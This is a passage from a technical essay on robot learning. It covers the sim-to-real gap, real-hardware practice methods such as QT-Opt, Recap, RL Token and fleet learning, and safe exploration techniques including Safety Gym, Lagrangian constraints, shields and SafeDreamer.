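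Hands are harder because manipulation depends on contact. OpenAI's simulator treated fingertips and blocks as rigid, although real fingertips deform. It also left out the screw holes in the hand, where the real block sometimes caught. Varying friction and mass cannot prepare a policy for effects the simulator leaves out. The policy never managed more than a few turns in a row with a ball, perhaps because the team had not varied the settings that govern rolling.

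Sensors can also be difficult to simulate. Andrychowicz and colleagues withheld the hand's touch sensors from the policy because their readings depended on air pressure and temperature as well as force. Cloth, food and cables bend in too many ways to describe with a short list of settings. In a crowd, the simulator would also have to predict how people react to the robot, and simulated traffic poses the same problem.

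Nikita Rudin, who runs the robotics company Flexion, explains in The TWIML AI Podcast's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* why even walking is still far from solved and how adding cameras makes the move from simulation to reality much harder.

### Simulators built from real scenes

Roboticists disagree about whether simulation can work as well for household and factory tasks as it has for walking. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, which first learned by imitating huge amounts of text and then improved through reinforcement learning. Robots would first imitate people on a large scale, then practise in simulators that engineers build from real scenes. Vedder is confident that these will be traditional physics simulators rather than learned ones like Dreamer 4's.

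The main reason is that robots trained only to imitate people still make too many mistakes, and Vedder thinks it is impractical for people to keep correcting them on every new task. Simulated practice could replace much of that work. *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized*, a 2021 essay by a roboticist at Google, lists other advantages: experiments are easier to repeat, learning raises fewer safety concerns, and nobody has to maintain thousands of robots that wear out at different rates.

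The comparison with language models is weaker in one respect. A maths problem used for training is the same kind of problem that the model will face later, and a computer can check the answer, whereas a simulated kitchen is only a copy of a real one. Cameras can capture the kitchen's shape and appearance, but somebody still has to measure or guess how heavy the pans are and how much the drawers stick.

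Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for real robot data over substitutes in the essay *Sporks of AGI*. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control are appealing because they closely match what that robot can do. But each recording takes a robot and a person's time, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of them turn out to be useful. Robots can also practise on their own hardware, as the next section describes.

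Much of the dispute is about whether it takes less work to build a good enough simulator for each task or to collect the experience on real machines. For walking, one simulator can prepare a robot for many places, so the work of building it isn't repeated for each one. A robot that tidies kitchens will meet thousands of objects, and it is still uncertain how much work it would take to simulate them all well.

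### Tests that need the real machine

The robotics company Figure runs one simulator-trained walking policy on ten of its humanoids without adjusting it for each robot. But Figure acknowledges in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that training in simulation guarantees success only on the simulated robots. A team therefore has to test the finished policy with the motors, sensors and computer it will use in service.

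Some faults appear only on the real robot. When KAIST HOUND ran fast, its feet hit the ground hard enough to disturb its lidar, a laser sensor for measuring distance, and sometimes to shut it down. A simulator with a perfect lidar would not have revealed this problem, which Kang and colleagues fixed with a 3D-printed shock absorber.

Seo and colleagues describe development as a cycle in which a team trains a policy, tries it on the robot, finds a mismatch, corrects the simulator and trains again. Faster training shortens the cycle, but the team has to repeat its tests after every round. Repairs can also make old results unreliable, as OpenAI found with its block policy. The tests should cover worn parts, low batteries, slippery floors and the most awkward objects it will handle, with a person ready to stop the robot.

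Developers also have to run many tests. A robot that completes ten trials out of ten could still have a true failure rate of about one in four. Public events provide some variety. *Robots smash grueling 3,100-step mountain climb in a world first* (Thompson, 2026) describes an event in November 2026 in which nearly 90 four-legged and humanoid robots tried to climb about 3,100 uneven stone steps on Mount Taishan in China. But to measure how often one robot falls, its makers would have to send it up many times, without the speedup that graphics processors give simulated trials.

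## Robot arms that practise on real hardware

A robot that practises on its own hardware has no reality gap, because it learns with the same motors, cameras and objects that it will use at work. But it can only gather experience in real time. Early projects at Google needed hundreds of thousands of attempts to teach robot arms one skill. Robots can now get much better at a task in a few hours or less, mainly because they start from a network that has already learned from people.

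### Hundreds of thousands of grasps

In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning and Large-Scale Data Collection* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues kept between 6 and 14 arms grasping objects for two months and recorded more than 800,000 attempts. They trained a network to predict the chance of a successful grasp from a camera image and a possible gripper movement. The arm used these predictions to correct its aim as it moved.

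*QT-Opt* (2018) used 580,000 grasps, which seven arms made in about 800 robot-hours over four months. Its algorithm adapts DQN, which compares every action, to an arm that can move in infinitely many ways. It rates 64 random movements, draws 64 more that resemble the best six, and chooses from those. A random policy would rarely have picked anything up, so a simple script with a success rate of 15 to 30 per cent made the early attempts. The learned policy took over once its success rate reached 50 per cent.

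After training on the 580,000 recorded grasps alone, the policy succeeded in 87 per cent of attempts on objects it had never handled. Training on another 28,000 grasps, made by the latest version of the policy as it learned, raised that to 96 per cent. The new grasps added less than 5 per cent to the data but removed about two thirds of the failures, probably because they exposed the policy's mistakes. More recent methods rely on the same effect.

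### What an hour of practice costs

Picking objects out of a bin is an unusually easy skill for a robot to practise. The robot drops each object back into the bin, which resets the scene, and comparing camera images shows whether it was holding anything. QT-Opt's arms could therefore run unattended at night and at weekends, and staff only had to swap the objects every four hours during the working day. Even so, the seven arms worked for 800 robot-hours in four months, about 4 per cent of the time they could have worked.

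For most tasks, a person has to set up every attempt. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reports in its post *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) that it took two hours to train an arm to plug in an Ethernet cable. Only 15 minutes of that produced robot data, and resets and other overhead took up the rest. At that rate, collecting an hour of data takes eight hours.

Training also requires judging whether each attempt succeeded. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried using a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to judge whether a simulated robot had closed a tap. The model was right 42 per cent of the time without reference images, which is worse than chance, and every time with pictures of the starting scene and the finished task. But it recognised only 20 per cent of successes when the arm was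 far from its position in the expert recordings, so the system has to choose carefully which image to show it. Wrong judgements do lasting damage because a robot rewarded for closing a tap halfway will learn to do that.

Hardware also fails, as OpenAI found with its robot hand. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a one-day run in which 22 of 96 robots had a total of 30 faults. Nine faults began in the chassis, joints, batteries or sensors, and most of the others began in computers or networks. The robots lost only 1.3 per cent of their time to faults and far more to pauses between attempts. Outside the lunch break, an average of only 65 robots were working at any moment.

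### Demonstrations first, then practice

Most of the newer systems start from a vision-language-action model (VLA) that has learned by imitating demonstrations, which people usually record by steering a robot remotely (teleoperation). A robot trained this way can already reach, grip and lift, so it succeeds some of the time from the start of a new task, unlike an agent that has to find the right sequence of actions by guessing.

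Imitation alone rarely makes a robot reliable. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains that small mistakes take the robot into situations that the recorded demonstrations don't cover, which leads to bigger mistakes. To correct this, the robot needs experience of its own mistakes.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in the paper *π∗0.6*, supply that experience with a method called Recap:

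1. They train a VLA and a value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot.
2. They train the VLA further on demonstrations of the target task.
3. The robot attempts the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
4. They update the value function with all the data collected for the task.
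5. The value function labels each recorded action as positive or negative, and the VLA trains on the actions together with their labels.
6. At work, the robot runs the VLA with the label set to positive.

Steps 3 to 5 can be repeated. The reward is −1 for each step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large penalty for failing, so in a successful attempt the value is minus the number of steps remaining. The label depends on the *advantage* of the action, which is

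A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the value function estimates that 600 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates 500. The robot has used 50 steps to get 100 steps closer to finishing, so A is +50. If it instead drops the cup and the estimate rises to 620 over those 50 steps, A is −70. Actions with A above a threshold for the task get the positive label, and so do all human corrections.

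This helps with credit assignment. If the robot picks up part of an espresso machine at a bad angle, the problem may appear only when it tries to fit the part into place. A good value function's estimate drops at the moment of the bad grasp, so the grasp gets the negative label. The labels also let the VLA learn from failed attempts without imitating them.

Amin and colleagues tested Recap on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. For T-shirts and shorts, they collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds, without human corrections. The success rate passed 90 per cent after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by half over the two rounds. For boxes, they collected 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with human corrections per round. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

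Practice on the robot more than doubled output and roughly halved the failure rate on the espresso task and the more varied laundry task. Final success rates were above 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry. Amin and colleagues also tried two other reinforcement learning methods, including a version of PPO, on the same data, and both did far worse than Recap.

### Fifteen minutes with an Ethernet cable

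Recap retrains a network with billions of parameters after each batch of attempts. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) keeps the VLA fixed during practice and trains two small networks alongside it.

They first fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations of the task. They also train an encoder to compress the VLA's internal representation of the scene into a short list of numbers, the *RL token*. A decoder must be able to rebuild the original representation from this token, which forces the token to keep most of the information. They then keep the VLA and the encoder fixed.

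During practice, the VLA proposes a movement, and a small actor network edits it. The actor's input is the token, the robot's own position readings and the VLA's proposal. A critic estimates how likely the edited movement is to lead to success soon. Training the actor minimises

L = −Q(x, a) + β·‖a − ã‖²

Here x is the token together with the position readings, a is the actor's movement, ã is the VLA's proposal and Q is the critic's estimate. The second term penalises large changes to the proposal, so the actor departs from it only when the critic predicts a worthwhile gain. The actor might still copy the proposal, so training hides the proposal from it half of the time.

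Each movement is a group of ten commands lasting a fifth of a second. The difficult part of these tasks takes 5 to 20 seconds, or 250 to 1,000 commands, and the only reward comes at the end. Grouping the commands cuts the number of decisions to between 25 and 100, so the algorithm has to propagate the reward back through fewer steps.

A person starts the robot under the VLA's control, decides when to switch to the actor, marks the result and can take over at any time. The VLA can later learn to make the switch itself. The small networks train while the robot works, with five updates for each new step of experience.

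On the Ethernet task, 15 minutes of practice cut the median attempt from 228 timesteps to 66, or from 4.6 seconds to 1.3. At 50 commands a second, 15 minutes is 45,000 commands, less than half the number of steps allowed in Atari 100K. People steering the robot took a median of 146 timesteps, and half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. The original VLA often touched the port, backed away and tried again. The trained policy pushed the plug in smoothly. If the plug caught, the policy kept pressing and wiggled it, which nobody had demonstrated.

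The VLA could already plug in the cable reliably, so practice mainly improved its speed. On a harder task, driving a tiny screw, its success rate in the critical phase rose from 20 to 65 per cent. Each of the four tasks took 400 to 1,000 attempts, or up to five hours of robot data.

The actor learned only the last, most precise part of each task. The VLA still found the cable, picked it up and brought it to the port. Success rates on the whole screw and zip-tie tasks were lower than on the last part alone, because mistakes in the earlier stages carried over.

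### The experience behind the fifteen minutes

Before the robot's 15 minutes of practice, Xu and colleagues had collected one to ten hours of demonstrations for each task, and the VLA had already learned from "tens of thousands of hours" of experience. If that means at least 10,000 hours, the VLA's earlier training used at least 40,000 times as much experience as the practice.

Other companies have collected more. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings, about 50 years of full-time work for one person. People made these recordings without robots, carrying handheld grippers with cameras through homes, shops, offices and factories, because teleoperation is slow, expensive and limited by the number of robots. Xiaomi then added about 10,000 hours of more carefully labelled data, including more than 7,200 hours from its own robots.

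The amount of data still seems to be a limit. Xiaomi trained the same network on different fractions of a 20,000-hour dataset. With 2,500 or 5,000 hours the network overfitted, but with 10,000 or 20,000 its predictions kept improving throughout training. Enlarging the network helped less than adding data.

Whether to count this experience depends on the question. For a new task, only the few hours of demonstrations and practice matter, since the VLA already exists. Judging how efficiently the whole system learns means counting the earlier hours too, but many tasks share them. If a VLA with 10,000 hours of training serves 1,000 tasks, each task's share is ten hours, about the same as its own demonstrations. If the VLA serves only one task, that task's share is all 10,000 hours, so there is no saving.

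Robots at work can also add to the shared training data. Physical Intelligence included data from Weave, whose robots handle laundry, in a VLA's early training. People had to step in half as often per load as with a version trained without this data, and repeated missed grasps fell by 42 per cent.

### When a person takes over

A supervisor can stop a robot before it crushes a plug or knocks over a coffee machine, and the robot can then learn from the recording how to recover. The actor in Xu and colleagues' system commits to a fifth of a second of movement at a time, about as long as a person takes to react, so a supervisor can catch an arm that is drifting off course more easily than one that suddenly jerks. The next section covers formal limits on accidents, which supervision does not provide.

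Keeping the actor's actions close to the VLA's also reduces failures during practice. Removing the penalty on large edits hurt performance more than any other change Xu and colleagues tested. When they hid the VLA's proposal from the actor, it eventually learned the Ethernet task just as well but failed more often while learning.

Human corrections can be poor training examples. *ROVE* (2026) studied a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, which is much harder to steer than an arm with a simple gripper. Operators who took over during a failure often hesitated or pulled the hand back while they adjusted to the robot's posture. A policy that imitated these corrections did worse on both test tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations.

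ROVE separates the awkward start of a correction from the useful part and trains a value function that favours the better outcomes in the data. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent for erasing a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 per cent for putting bread in a toaster.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, use corrections to decide how freely the robot may experiment. A separate network learns to predict how a person would change the VLA's proposal and how consistent that change would be. Practice then has to satisfy

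(1/D) · Σ (a_i − h_i)² / σ_i² ≤ ε

Here a_i is one of the D numbers that describe the movement, h_i is the predicted human value for that number, σ_i is the predicted spread of the corrections and ε is a fixed limit. Suppose people's corrections vary by one degree at one joint and by three degrees at another. The same departure from h_i then counts nine times as much at the first joint as at the second, so the robot experiments more at joints where people's corrections vary more.

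Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with their own version of RL token. Both methods started with about 20 recorded episodes of corrections, then practised for 70 episodes on each real task and 25 in simulation. The table shows success rates in per cent, and its last two columns show the percentage of practice steps in which a person controlled the robot.

| Task | Before practice | RL token | BEE | Human control, RL token | Human control, BEE |
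|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90.0 | 58.3 | 100.0 | 22.5 | 12.2 |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0.0 | 21.7 | 85.0 | 62.1 | 17.0 |
| Align a cloth | 36.7 | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 65.3 |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28.3 | 76.7 | 90.0 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Average | 38.8 | 57.5 | 91.2 | 49.0 | 30.5 |

BEE's advantage is largest when practice is short. On the charger task, RL token made the policy worse within the budget but reached 96.7 per cent with about three times as much data. BEE is therefore more sample-efficient on that task, but the robot can eventually do the job about as well with either method. Zhao and colleagues also used an older VLA than Xu and colleagues, which may have affected the comparison. On the cloth task, BEE relied heavily on human help, with a person controlling the robot for about two thirds of its practice.

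### Ninety-six robots in a day

Adding robots collects experience faster but doesn't make the algorithm more sample-efficient. The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* collected 9,834 episodes and 660 robot-hours between 10:37 and 18:30, with a one-hour lunch break. QT-Opt took four months to collect 800 robot-hours.

The robots first learned from demonstrations and human corrections. After that, people only reset the scene, marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and watched for danger. The policy then learned by imitating the fleet's own successes.

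When an attempt failed, the system took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searched the successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained more often on what the robots had done at those moments in the successful attempts. In a test with 16 robots packing phones, the policy started with a success rate of 79.2 per cent. Training with this selection raised the rate to 86.7 per cent, while imitating successes without it lowered the rate to 64.2 per cent.

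The final policies ran on two robots of the same model that had not contributed any training data, with 120 trials per task:

| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plug in a charger and unplug a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assemble a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Pack a phone and accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

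The policies beat six human teleoperators on every task, by an average of 16.7 percentage points. The teleoperators were steering the same robots, and could presumably pack a phone by hand with little trouble.

Each robot practised for the same time regardless of fleet size, so 96 robots had six times as much experience as 16. On the packing task, the extra experience reduced the failure rate from 13.3 to 1.7 per cent. With only eight robots, however, practice made the policy worse at packing phones and assembling stools, perhaps because the robots had too few successes to match the variety of failures.

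The robots did not have to wait for each other. If every update had required one new episode from each robot, the fleet would have collected only a third as many episodes. The method removed the need for expert operators during practice, but people still had to handle 24 finished attempts a minute, and the work of resetting and judging grows with the fleet.

### New objects and full shifts

These experiments give mixed evidence about how well the robots handle unfamiliar objects. QT-Opt practised with a changing supply of objects and did well on new ones. Recap's laundry policy practised on 11 types of item, and Physical Intelligence showed it folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The policy's measured success rate on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items, stayed below 90 per cent. RL token practised with particular screws and plugs from slightly varied starting positions, and the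 96-robot project tested new robots rather than new objects. A robot that practises briefly on one set of objects may need more practice when the parts change.

Amin and colleagues also report that a robot made espresso continuously for 13 hours, while the company's post describes a run from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, which would be 18 hours. In a factory, the robot assembled and labelled 59 boxes for packing chocolates. These runs show that the system can work for hours, but it may still spoil some of the drinks in an uninterrupted run.

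Even a high success rate leaves many failures over a working day. QT-Opt's arms succeeded 96 per cent of the time on new objects. At that rate, a robot handling one part a minute would fail on about 19 of its 480 attempts in an eight-hour shift, or once every 25 minutes.

Nineteen failures per shift may be acceptable if the robot notices its mistakes and tries again. If a person has to spend two minutes fixing each one, the robot needs 38 minutes of help per shift, and one person could look after about 12 robots at most. The success rate also doesn't show how the robot fails, since leaving a part in its tray and dropping it on someone's foot each count as one failure.

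To have an even chance of finishing a shift without a failure, the robot could fail no more than about once in 700 attempts on average. None of the tests above was large enough to show that. The phone-packing policy failed twice in 120 trials, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 6 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a robot fails no more than once in 700 attempts would take about 2,100 attempts without a failure.

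At one attempt a minute, 2,100 test attempts would take one robot 35 hours but a fleet of 96 only about 22 minutes. A large fleet can speed up testing as well as learning, which matters because every update produces a new policy to test. But testing 96 robots on the same parts at identical tables would provide little evidence of how the policy handles a damaged part or a person reaching across the table.

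## Safety Gym, and accidents during learning

A robot that learns by trial and error can break things or hurt people while it is still learning its task. If an untrained agent has an accident in one episode in 100 and needs 10,000 episodes to learn, it will have about 100 accidents unless the rate falls during training. If the rate halves every 1,000 episodes, the total drops to about 14. An agent that needs only 1,000 episodes will have about 10 accidents even if the rate never falls. *Safe exploration* is the problem of letting an agent try unfamiliar actions without causing unacceptable harm.

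Rare accidents are a different problem because the agent hardly ever gets to learn from them. If a type of accident happens once in a million episodes, an agent that trains for 10,000 episodes has a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. If its owners then run the finished policy for ten million episodes, they should expect about ten such accidents, which the agent did not learn to avoid in training.

### Robots among vases and gremlins

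In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for measuring accidents during learning. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain that they expected simulators to model people and other complex systems poorly, so more training would have to happen in the real world.

Safety Gym has three robots. Point slides on a flat surface, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. Depending on the task, the robot must reach a goal, press the right button or push a box into place. It may also have to keep out of marked danger zones and avoid fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

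At each step, the simulator gives the agent a reward for progress and, separately, a cost of 1 if it did anything unsafe. Ordinary reinforcement learning would combine the two by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the drawback with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. If the fine is too high, the car may learn nothing, and it is hard to tell in advance which fine will produce an acceptable number of collisions.

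*Constrained reinforcement learning* lets the designer choose the acceptable number directly. The agent has to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected return of policy π, J_c is its expected total cost per episode, and d is the limit. Ray and colleagues set d at 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000.

### A fine that adjusts itself

The *Lagrangian method* solves the constrained problem by changing the fine during training. It looks for

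max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0 of J_r(θ) − λ·(J_c(θ) − d)

Here θ is the policy network's settings and λ is the fine for each unsafe step. The agent improves its policy using the current fine, and the algorithm then updates the fine:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_c − d))

where η is a small step size. The fine rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut through a danger zone, which earns 2 extra points but adds 10 unsafe steps. The shortcut is worth taking as long as λ is below 0.2. If λ starts at zero, η is 0.001, and the robot averages 65 unsafe steps per episode, which is 40 over the limit, then each update adds 0.04 to λ. After six updates λ is 0.24 and the shortcut is no longer worth taking, but the robot has been over the limit the whole time.

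If the robot stops taking the shortcut and its cost drops to 5, each update lowers the fine, λ, by 0.02. After three updates λ is 0.18 and the shortcut is worth taking again. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which introduced a successor to Safety Gym, reports that the cost swings above and below the limit in this way under Lagrangian methods. A version that also adjusts the fine according to how quickly the cost is changing spent less of its training far over the limit.

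### What the 2019 comparison found

Ray and colleagues tested PPO and its forerunner TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), both without a constraint and with the Lagrangian method added. They also tested CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which calculates a new penalty at every update and is designed to stay within the limit throughout training. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and Doggo for ten times as long.

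The table gives averages over 18 tasks, with three runs per task, as a fraction of what unconstrained PPO scored. "Excess cost" is how far the policy's cost was over the limit at the end of training. "Cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
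| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian versions nearly met the limit but lost most of the return. CPO, which had looked better in earlier research, stayed well over the limit, and Ray and colleagues blame errors in its approximations. Doggo, which learned to walk and score well without constraints, did worst with them. Its return fell to 0 with PPO and to about 8 per cent of the unconstrained level with TRPO. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that better settings might improve the results.

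The trade-off can be milder on easier tasks. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, adding the Lagrangian method to PPO cut the cost by 98 per cent and the reward by 45 per cent on tasks with a speed limit.

### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

A policy that meets the limit at the end of training may have had thousands of accidents before then. The excess cost in the table describes only the end of training, while the cost rate covers all of it. If the cost rate times the episode length is no more than d, the average training episode was within the limit. Early episodes can still have exceeded the limit, because a long safe period afterwards pulls the average down.

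*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark comparisons look only at the final policy's return and cost. That is reasonable for an agent that trains in a simulator, where early collisions hurt nobody, but an agent that learns in a warehouse also needs to be judged on its collisions during training.

Ray and colleagues point out that standard model-free algorithms without a replay buffer must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. Poor sample efficiency therefore directly increases the number of accidents. The researchers expected methods with a memory or a learned model to do better.

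The limit also allows many unsafe steps. An agent that averaged exactly 25 per episode would take 250,000 over 10,000 episodes. That average could come from 25 in every episode, or from 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and none in the rest. Constraints on the worst episodes or on every situation are stricter, but harder to enforce.

Setting the limit to zero has not solved this. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) explain that as the limit nears zero, earlier Lagrangian methods often break it or fail to do the task. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tests ten established methods with a limit of zero on the more crowded Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A method can rank first for reward there only if its probability of being safe is at least 50 per cent, which is a very low threshold if a robot must never break the limit.

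### Shields that block actions

A *shield* is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two designs. In one, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In the other, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

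Their example is a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The agent controls the inlet valve and tries to save energy, without knowing how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The designers know only that water flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second, that it flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and that the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

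The method computes the shield by treating the problem as a game against the worst flows these bounds allow. Opening the valve commits the agent to as much as 6 litres of extra water, so the shield stops the agent from opening it when the level is above 93 litres. It also forces the valve open when the level gets too low. Within those rules, the agent can experiment freely.

When outcomes depend on chance, a shield can use a risk threshold instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

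risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and p(s′) is the probability of an accident from there even if the agent plays as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above the threshold. A threshold of 5 per cent sounds cautious, but an agent that takes a separate 5 per cent risk 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of at least one accident.

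To build a shield, designers need to know what counts as unsafe and have at least a rough model of how the environment behaves. Pranger and Könighofer say that few reinforcement learning researchers use shields, partly because many lack the expertise to build this model. Their software connects shields to standard training tools and generates the models automatically for a set of simple grid worlds, but users must write their own models for other environments.

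A shield can speed up learning or slow it down. In the experiments of *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents performed better during training with a shield. But when the shield was removed, their policies caused more violations than policies trained without one, presumably because the agents had never had to learn what it was blocking. The shield therefore has to stay on during deployment.

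*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found, by contrast, that ATACOM, a safety layer that modifies a robot's movements to keep them within limits, slowed learning, most of all at the start. The paper proposes scaling down only movements towards a limit.

### A cautious policy in reserve

Instead of a model of every danger, an agent can start with a policy that is safe but not very good, and hand control to it when things get risky. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use this idea in an algorithm called SOOPER. Before each action, SOOPER checks whether

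C + γ^t · Q(s, a) < d

C is the cost of the episode so far. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes action a and the cautious policy controls the robot from then on. The estimate is higher where the learned model is uncertain. The agent takes action a if the total is under the limit, and otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

Ignoring the discount, suppose the cost limit is 25 and the agent has used up 10. It can take an action with a pessimistic estimate of 12 for further cost, because the total would be 22, but not one with an estimate of 18, which would bring the total to 28. Since the agent checks this before every action, it should always be able to retreat without exceeding the limit.

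The agent also trains in its learned model, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. The final reward is a low estimate of the reward that policy would then receive, so the agent learns to avoid handing over control when it can do better safely.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. The cautious policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs on the real car, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. In simulation, it stayed within the limit on all five tasks where the training physics differed from the test physics, and on each task it did at least as well as any other method that met the limit.

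### Working outwards from safe behaviour

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with many possible models of the robot, all consistent with what the designers know. A new policy is allowed only if

J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every model f_m

With enough models, at least one is probably close to the real robot, and the margin Δ covers the remaining difference. New data rules out some possibilities, so more policies pass the test and the agent can try more ambitious behaviour. The agent must also choose policies that provide enough information about the robot, and it stops exploring when no safe policy can do so.

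This requires at least one starting policy that is safe in every initial model. The agent can then reach only policies connected to that starting policy by a chain of safe changes. If the agent could reach a better way of driving only by going through dangerous ones, the guarantee of a near-optimal result does not cover it.

On two simulated balancing tasks, the algorithm stayed within the limit at every iteration and came close to the best possible return. A version that checked only the average model, without allowing for uncertainty, broke the limit on both. Vignola and colleagues also trained a race car on hardware, starting from recordings of real driving. In three runs, the car improved while the energy it lost in collisions stayed under the limit.

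The mathematical guarantee does not fully cover the hardware test, because it applies to Gaussian process models and may require a very large number of samples, while the car used a small group of neural networks. Both race car projects also limited only the expected total cost, so an individual run could still hit a tyre.

### Accidents inside a learned model

Huang and colleagues' SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, the Minecraft agent that practises inside a learned model. SafeDreamer's model predicts costs as well as rewards, so many of the agent's collisions can happen in the model instead of the environment. In one version, the agent imagines a batch of possible action sequences before each move. If enough of them stay under the cost limit, it chooses among those by reward. Otherwise, it looks for the sequences with the lowest cost.

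On five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images, a version that trains its policy on imagined sequences had safety costs 94.3 per cent lower than LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method, and earned similar rewards. It trained for 2 million steps, a fifth of the number used for the Point and Car robots in 2019. An agent could keep its safety cost at zero by standing still, but several earlier methods failed to find even that solution or needed a great deal of training to find it.

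SafeDreamer needs less advance knowledge than the other approaches, but it doesn't guarantee safety during training. It learns to predict unsafe steps from real examples, so some have to happen first or appear in recordings. Huang and colleagues report safe behaviour from early in training, which suggests that common hazards take few examples to learn. A one-in-a-million accident will probably be missing from the real examples, and therefore from the imagined practice.

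### Can a learner be both ignorant and safe?

Suppose one of two identical buttons opens a door and the other sets off an explosion. An agent that knows nothing else has an even chance of causing the explosion the first time it presses a button, whatever algorithm it uses. It can stay safe by pressing neither, but then it never opens the door.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a much more general version in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents guaranteed to eventually approach the best possible performance in any environment a computer could simulate. To keep that guarantee, an agent has to keep trying everything, because a neglected option might turn out to be the best. They show that any given event will then, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction,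 the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

The proof assumes that the agent can't find a way to get almost the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake, which is true in a game that restarts but not when driving a car.

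I think the theorem is convincing for agents that start out knowing nothing about their world, but it is a weak argument against practical robots, whose designers can settle for much less than the best performance in every conceivable world. Cohen and colleagues accept less with an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent with a mentor probably won't cause an event that has never happened before. Such an agent would presumably also miss some good things that nobody has tried.

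The knowledge an agent needs can be quite rough. The water tank's designers knew only approximate limits on the flow, and SOOPER's cautious policy earned about half as much reward as the policy it helped to train. But the knowledge still has to be correct. If the outflow could reach 2 litres a second, closing the valve with 4 litres in the tank would let it run dry in two seconds, before the agent was allowed to open the valve again.

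Obtaining that knowledge also takes data. For one Safety Gym task, Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy on 2 million recorded steps, as many as SafeDreamer used for its whole training. Collecting those recordings on a real robot could cause accidents, which a fair count should include. Safety Gym also tells the agent which steps were unsafe and labels the objects its sensors detect. A household robot would have to work out for itself which things on a table are fragile, ideally without breaking any.

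## Sepsis treatment, where the learner may not experiment

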